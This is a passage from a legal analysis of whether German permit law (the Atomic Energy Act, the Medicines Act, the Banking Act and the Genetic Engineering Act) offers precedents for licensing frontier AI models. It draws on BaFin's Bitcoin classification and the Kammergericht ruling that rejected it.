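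The Atomic Energy Act is stricter. Section 7, which the Constitutional Court upheld in the Kalkar case, requires a licence to build, operate or hold a nuclear installation, to modify it substantially and to decommission it. An information page by the federal government and the Länder, *German Atomic Energy Act (Atomgesetz)*, lists six criteria:

1. Nothing casts doubt on the reliability of the applicant and the responsible managers, and those managers are qualified.
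2. The other staff know how to operate the installation safely.
3. The applicant has taken the necessary precautions against damage, in line with the latest science and technology.
4. It can pay compensation if something goes wrong.
5. It has protected the installation against sabotage and other interference.
6. The site does not conflict with overriding public interests, particularly the environment.

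An applicant that meets all six criteria still has no automatic right to the licence, because the act specifies only when the authority *may* grant it. Parliament has ruled out further licences for new power plants, so the criteria now matter for modifications and dismantling.

A company cannot launch a medicine that needs approval from Germany's medicines agency until the agency grants it. A developer, however, may release an AI model unless an authority has a legal ground to intervene, so inaction by the BNetzA would not delay a frontier model.

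Under the testing order, an individual developer that is now free to sell would have to wait for officials first. The decision to forbid a free activity belongs to a legislature, and an official cannot make it by calling the order a "condition" for release.

### Conditions attached to a permit

Once a permit requirement exists, regulators can do more than grant or refuse an application. They often grant it with ancillary conditions, like those the KI-MIG allows for inspectors. Schmidt-Holtmann (2009), in *Nebenbestimmungen*, a handout for law students, explains that these conditions can remove an obstacle that would otherwise force the authority to refuse. For example, a city might allow a pub with a beer garden if the landlord closes the garden at ten.

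Section 36 of the Administrative Procedure Act lists five ways an authority can qualify a permit. It can limit the permit in time, make it depend on an uncertain future event, reserve the right to revoke it, attach an obligation, or reserve the right to attach obligations later. A permit that depends on an event has no effect until the event happens, whereas a permit with an obligation is effective from the start and the authority can enforce the obligation separately.

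If German law required a permit for frontier models, both sample orders would fit this scheme easily. The authority could make the permit take effect only after a 30-day evaluation, and it could require the developer to report later training runs.

Section 36 also limits the conditions authorities may attach to a permit. Under the first paragraph of the Bavarian version, *Art. 36 Nebenbestimmungen zum Verwaltungsakt*, if an applicant has a right to the permit, the authority may attach a condition only if another legal provision allows it or if the condition is meant to ensure that the applicant meets the statutory requirements. An authority with discretion has more freedom, but it must use that discretion for the purposes of the statute and may not attach a condition that defeats the purpose of the permit. The Banking Act similarly allows BaFin to attach obligations to a licence only within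 the purpose of that act.

The Atomic Energy Act goes further than the general rules. Its section 17 covers restrictions, obligations and revocation (*Atomic Energy Act*, bilingual edition, 2016). It lets an authority impose new obligations long after granting a licence if safety requires them, even on an operator whose reactor met every requirement when it opened.

An AI regulator would find the power to add conditions to an existing permit very useful, because people often discover what a model can do only after its release. But a frontier developer holds no permit, so any condition an authority imposed on it would be a new, free-standing order.

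### Could a data centre permit carry the condition?

Developers that train in Germany need some permits, though not for their models. A large data centre needs a building permit. A very large one often also needs a permit under the Federal Immission Control Act for its emergency diesel generators, which together can burn as much fuel as a small power station. The permitting authority could try to add an obligation to report, within two weeks, every training run above 10^25 operations.

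This would probably fail under the first paragraph of § 36. An applicant who meets the legal requirements has a right to either permit, and reporting training runs is not among those requirements. Section 12 of the Immission Control Act, which Schmidt-Holtmann mentions as one of the special rules on ancillary conditions, allows such conditions only as far as they are necessary to ensure that a plant meets the act's requirements, which mainly concern exhaust fumes, noise and similar effects.

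A court could hardly extend the Immission Control Act's protection against "other dangers" from a plant to a model's hacking skills, though this is the regulator's best reply. Lawyers use the phrase for physical events such as fires, explosions, or ice that flies off a wind turbine. The generators are the same whatever the computers next to them are used for. The danger comes from the model, and it would be just as great if the developer had trained the model in Norway.

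An authority could therefore limit test runs of the generators to weekday mornings, because the noise affects the neighbours. It could not require the operator to hand over a model for evaluation, because that is unrelated to what the permit regulates. The ban on tying leads to the same result for contracts.

An unlawful condition can still work in practice if nobody challenges it in time. A company that has already ordered thousands of chips may prefer to file a short report rather than sue. But it can usually challenge the condition alone and keep the permit, if the permit makes sense without the condition.

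Even if nobody challenged a permit condition, it would cover few frontier models. The operator is often a cloud company that rents its chips to others, so the condition would not bind the developer. A developer that trained its model abroad would not need the German permit.

The Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires operators of larger data centres to report figures such as their energy consumption once a year. A 29-day training run on ten thousand chips might use around ten million kilowatt-hours, if each chip with its share of cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, and this would be visible in the annual total. But officials could not tell from the total whether the electricity was used for one large training run or for answering customers' questions.

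### BaFin and Bitcoin

A regulator could also try to apply an existing permit requirement to AI, even though parliament wrote it for something else. BaFin did this with Bitcoin, and it worked for several years.

Under § 32 of the Banking Act, a company needs a licence to deal commercially in financial instruments for other people. The act's definition of financial instruments includes "units of account" (Rechnungseinheiten), which are used to compare values but are not legal tender, such as the International Monetary Fund's special drawing rights. BaFin classified bitcoins as financial instruments as early as 2011, according to Simmons & Simmons' *BitCoin-Trading* (2018).

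BaFin enforced this view by ordering two crypto exchanges to stop doing business, one in April 2017 and the other in January 2018, according to *ICO*, an article in a banking journal. Companies without a German licence could serve German customers only if the customers approached them first. Clifford Chance's *Bitcoin not a financial instrument* (2018) reports that BaFin's practice kept most companies in the sector from actively expanding into Germany.

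The test case concerned a man who ran a Bitcoin trading platform without a licence, an offence that can carry up to five years in prison. According to Mondaq's *German criminal court defies regulatory practice of the financial regulator BaFin*, the local court in Berlin-Tiergarten found that he had acted negligently and fined him, but the next court acquitted him. The prosecutors appealed again, and on 25 September 2018 Berlin's highest ordinary court, the Kammergericht, decided in his favour.

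The judges held that Bitcoin was not a unit of account, so trading in it needed no licence under § 32. SKW Schwarz's *Berlin Court of Appeal* summarises their reasons: no central bank or public authority issues Bitcoin, few people recognise it as a measure of value, and its price is too unpredictable to use for comparing goods.

The judges also criticised BaFin, which had presented its classification as settled in a guidance note. According to *Norman Wirth: BaFin geht zu weit* (2018), the court accused BaFin of overstepping its assigned responsibilities. The court dealt with Bitcoin and the definition of a unit of account, so a digital token that works like a share could still fall under securities law. The commentary therefore goes too far in concluding that BaFin had lost its competence over crypto-assets in general.

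The case supports only limited conclusions. It was a criminal trial, and criminal courts cannot extend an offence beyond its wording to the defendant's disadvantage. Much of the legal literature agreed with BaFin, as *ICO* acknowledges, so an administrative court might have decided differently. The judgment did not formally bind BaFin in its supervisory work, and BaFin did not change its practice.

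Parliament then settled the question by adding "crypto-assets" (Kryptowerte) to the Banking Act as a separate kind of financial instrument from 1 January 2020. The definition covers digital representations of value that people accept as a means of payment or hold as an investment, and that no central bank or public authority has issued or guaranteed. The lack of official issue or guarantee had been one reason Bitcoin fell outside the old category. Parliament also required companies that store crypto-assets for others to hold a licence, with a transitional rule for those already in business. The EU's crypto-assets regulation, MiCA, has since replaced much of this national regime.

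An AI regulator would start from a weaker position than BaFin did. BaFin had a licence requirement with a vague term that many lawyers thought covered Bitcoin. No German licence requirement contains a term that comes as close to covering AI models. A regulator would therefore have to apply a requirement by analogy, extending it to a case outside its wording because that case resembles the ones it covers. Lawyers accept analogies mainly where the legislature overlooked something, and most reject them as a basis for new burdens on private parties. The lack of a permit requirement for AI models does not look like an oversight, since the AI Act relies on notification and self-testing instead.

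A regulator probably could not rely on frontier developers to comply for as long as companies did with BaFin. In the seven years before the judgment, companies obeyed BaFin or stayed away, and the practice changed the market whether or not it was lawful. It lasted partly because challenging it was risky, as a company that ignored BaFin might face prosecution. Frontier developers can afford to challenge an order immediately, and they would not have to commit an offence first. The e-cigarette manufacturers, whose products a ministry had wrongly described as medicines, also obtained a court ruling within a few years.

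### Four industries and frontier AI

In each of the four industries, the permit requirement belongs to a larger set of rules. The statute also settles what the applicant must show and what the authority can do afterwards:

| | Reactors | Medicines | Banks | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | Atomic Energy Act, § 7 | Medicines Act, § 21 | Banking Act, § 32 | Genetic Engineering Act | AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 |
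| What needs a permit | An installation at a particular site | A product for stated uses | A company's banking business | Riskier facilities and work, field releases, products | Nothing |
| Trigger | Construction, operation or a major change | First sale | Start of business | Start of work, release or sale | No permit trigger; notification at the compute threshold |
| Accepted test method | Engineering analysis and inspections | Laboratory studies and clinical trials | Capital calculations, checks on managers | Classification by four safety levels | None that experts agree on |
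| Burden of proof | Applicant must show sufficient precautions | Applicant must show quality, effect and acceptable risks | Applicant must show enough capital and suitable managers | Operator must submit a risk assessment | Developer documents its own tests; the Commission must justify restrictions |
| Power to stop | Orders under § 19, revocation | Suspension, revocation, recall | Closure, revocation | Prohibition, revocation | Commission under Article 93; police if there is a concrete danger |

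(For banks that take deposits, the European Central Bank now grants the licence, and BaFin prepares the decision.)

In German nuclear law, the powers to intervene against an operator each have their own provision, separate from the licence requirement. According to the government page *Licensing and supervision*, reactors remain under continuous supervision from the start of construction until the end of decommissioning. According to HfWU's *Atomgesetz*, a university summary of the act, the authority can order an operator to end any situation that violates the act or the licence, and it can require particular protective measures. If it revokes the licence, it may have to pay compensation, unless the operator gave false information or broke the rules, or a danger arose later. A licence requirement for AI developers would not by itself give a regulator any of these powers.

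Medicines show how much the legal form matters. When thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, no federal statute required its manufacturer to prove that it was safe. The first Medicines Act, passed in 1961, required manufacturers only to register their products. The manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November of that year, after it had caused severe malformations in thousands of children. Parliament did not introduce today's authorisation procedure until 1976.

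Registration resembles the reporting order, because the state learns that a product exists but does not examine it. Authorisation is much stricter than the testing order, because a medicine has to pass and the agency has seven months to decide. A developer could fairly complain about the missing statute, but would find it harder to argue that the test was unusually harsh.

Genetic engineering is a closer match. The act that followed the Kassel decision sorts laboratory work into four safety levels. At the lowest level, operators only have to notify the authority and may then begin. At the second, they have to notify it and normally wait 45 days, after which they may start if it has not objected. The two highest levels need a permit. The first level is roughly a reporting order and the second roughly a testing order with a longer wait, and even the mildest of these duties needed a statute.

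### Differences that a statute could not remove

The lack of a permit requirement is a legal gap that the Bundestag could close, as far as EU law allows, or that the EU could close itself. Other differences come from the technology and would remain under even the best possible statute.

The first difference from licensed industries is that people can copy a model's parameters. An authority can keep a reactor closed, and a drug manufacturer can trace a faulty batch of tablets to pharmacies and recall most of it. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which somebody with a one-gigabit connection can download in about 27 minutes. Once other people have the file, revoking the developer's permit would stop the developer but would not stop them from using the model.

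This applies only to models that developers publish for download. A model that stays on the company's servers is easier to switch off than a reactor, which needs cooling long after it has shut down. A permit law for AI could therefore require a longer wait before a model is published for download than before it is offered from the company's servers. The ability to copy a downloadable model weakens the comparison with reactors, but it is also a reason for stricter control before release, so the case for testing remains as strong.

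Models also change after their release, so a permit would describe a model only as it was on the day of the test. An engineer cannot replace a power plant's core quickly and unnoticed, and a tablet contains the same substance from month to month. But developers update their models constantly, and customers train them further and connect them to software tools. A model that failed at hacking alone may succeed with the right tools.

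Under the TÜV plan, evaluators would assess models in operation, considering a model's abilities together with its safeguards and actual conditions of use. This is sensible but expensive, because thousands of companies may use the same model in different ways, while a reactor inspector has one control room to visit.

Foreign development is a smaller obstacle than people tend to assume. Many medicines sold in Germany come from American or Swiss companies, and they need authorisation because the requirement attaches to the sale in Germany. Banking law also applies across borders, and it covered foreign crypto companies while BaFin treated Bitcoin as a unit of account. A statute could likewise prohibit offering an untested model to German customers.

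A German permit requirement could not protect Germans from a model's use elsewhere. A medicine that Germany has not authorised mainly endangers the people who take it, but criminals abroad could still use an unauthorised model against German targets. An international framework of the kind the TÜV-Verband wants would address this risk better than a German permit.

The most serious difference is the state of the tests. A clinical trial compares a medicine with a placebo or the standard treatment, and if it is large and careful enough, it produces positive evidence that the medicine works and that its side effects are tolerable. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, explains that frontier testers usually look for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and do not verify that a model is safe or reliable. It adds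 that the tests lack standardised coordination.

Safety tests can give stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a replica of a hospital network, evaluators know it is capable of doing so. If it doesn't, it may be harmless, or the evaluators may have prompted it in the wrong way. If parliament put a reactor operator's burden of proof on frontier developers, they might be unable to meet it with any model, in which case the permit requirement would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but parliament should debate it openly rather than introduce it through a standard of proof.

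### Where the comparison does hold

Immature tests don't rule out licensing, because much of what regulators check in the older industries doesn't involve testing the product. BaFin licenses new banks without proof that they will never fail, after checking that they have enough capital to absorb losses and that their managers are honest and competent.

Of the six criteria for a nuclear licence, only the third is mainly about whether the technology is safe. An AI statute could adapt several of the others now. An authority can find out whether a developer's managers have lied to regulators before, whether its engineers know how to respond when a model escapes from a test environment, whether it has enough insurance to pay for the damage, and how well it protects its models' parameters against theft. Officials could carry out these checks with methods they already use elsewhere, though the checks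 would not reveal what a model can do.

The regulation of older industries also confirms that parliament may control a product before anyone has proved harm, as it did with genetically modified crops. A permit requirement for frontier models would still have to be proportionate, and it would burden developers more than either sample order would.

Reactors also offer a precedent for legislating quickly. In 1957 the Bundestag failed to agree on nuclear legislation, while a research reactor in Garching, near Munich, was nearly ready. Bavaria's parliament passed a provisional act in July, and the reactor started up in October, more than two years before the federal Atomic Energy Act. The provisional act required a permit for reactors until a permanent law was ready. It did not try to settle how a nuclear industry would develop, which scientists could not yet predict.
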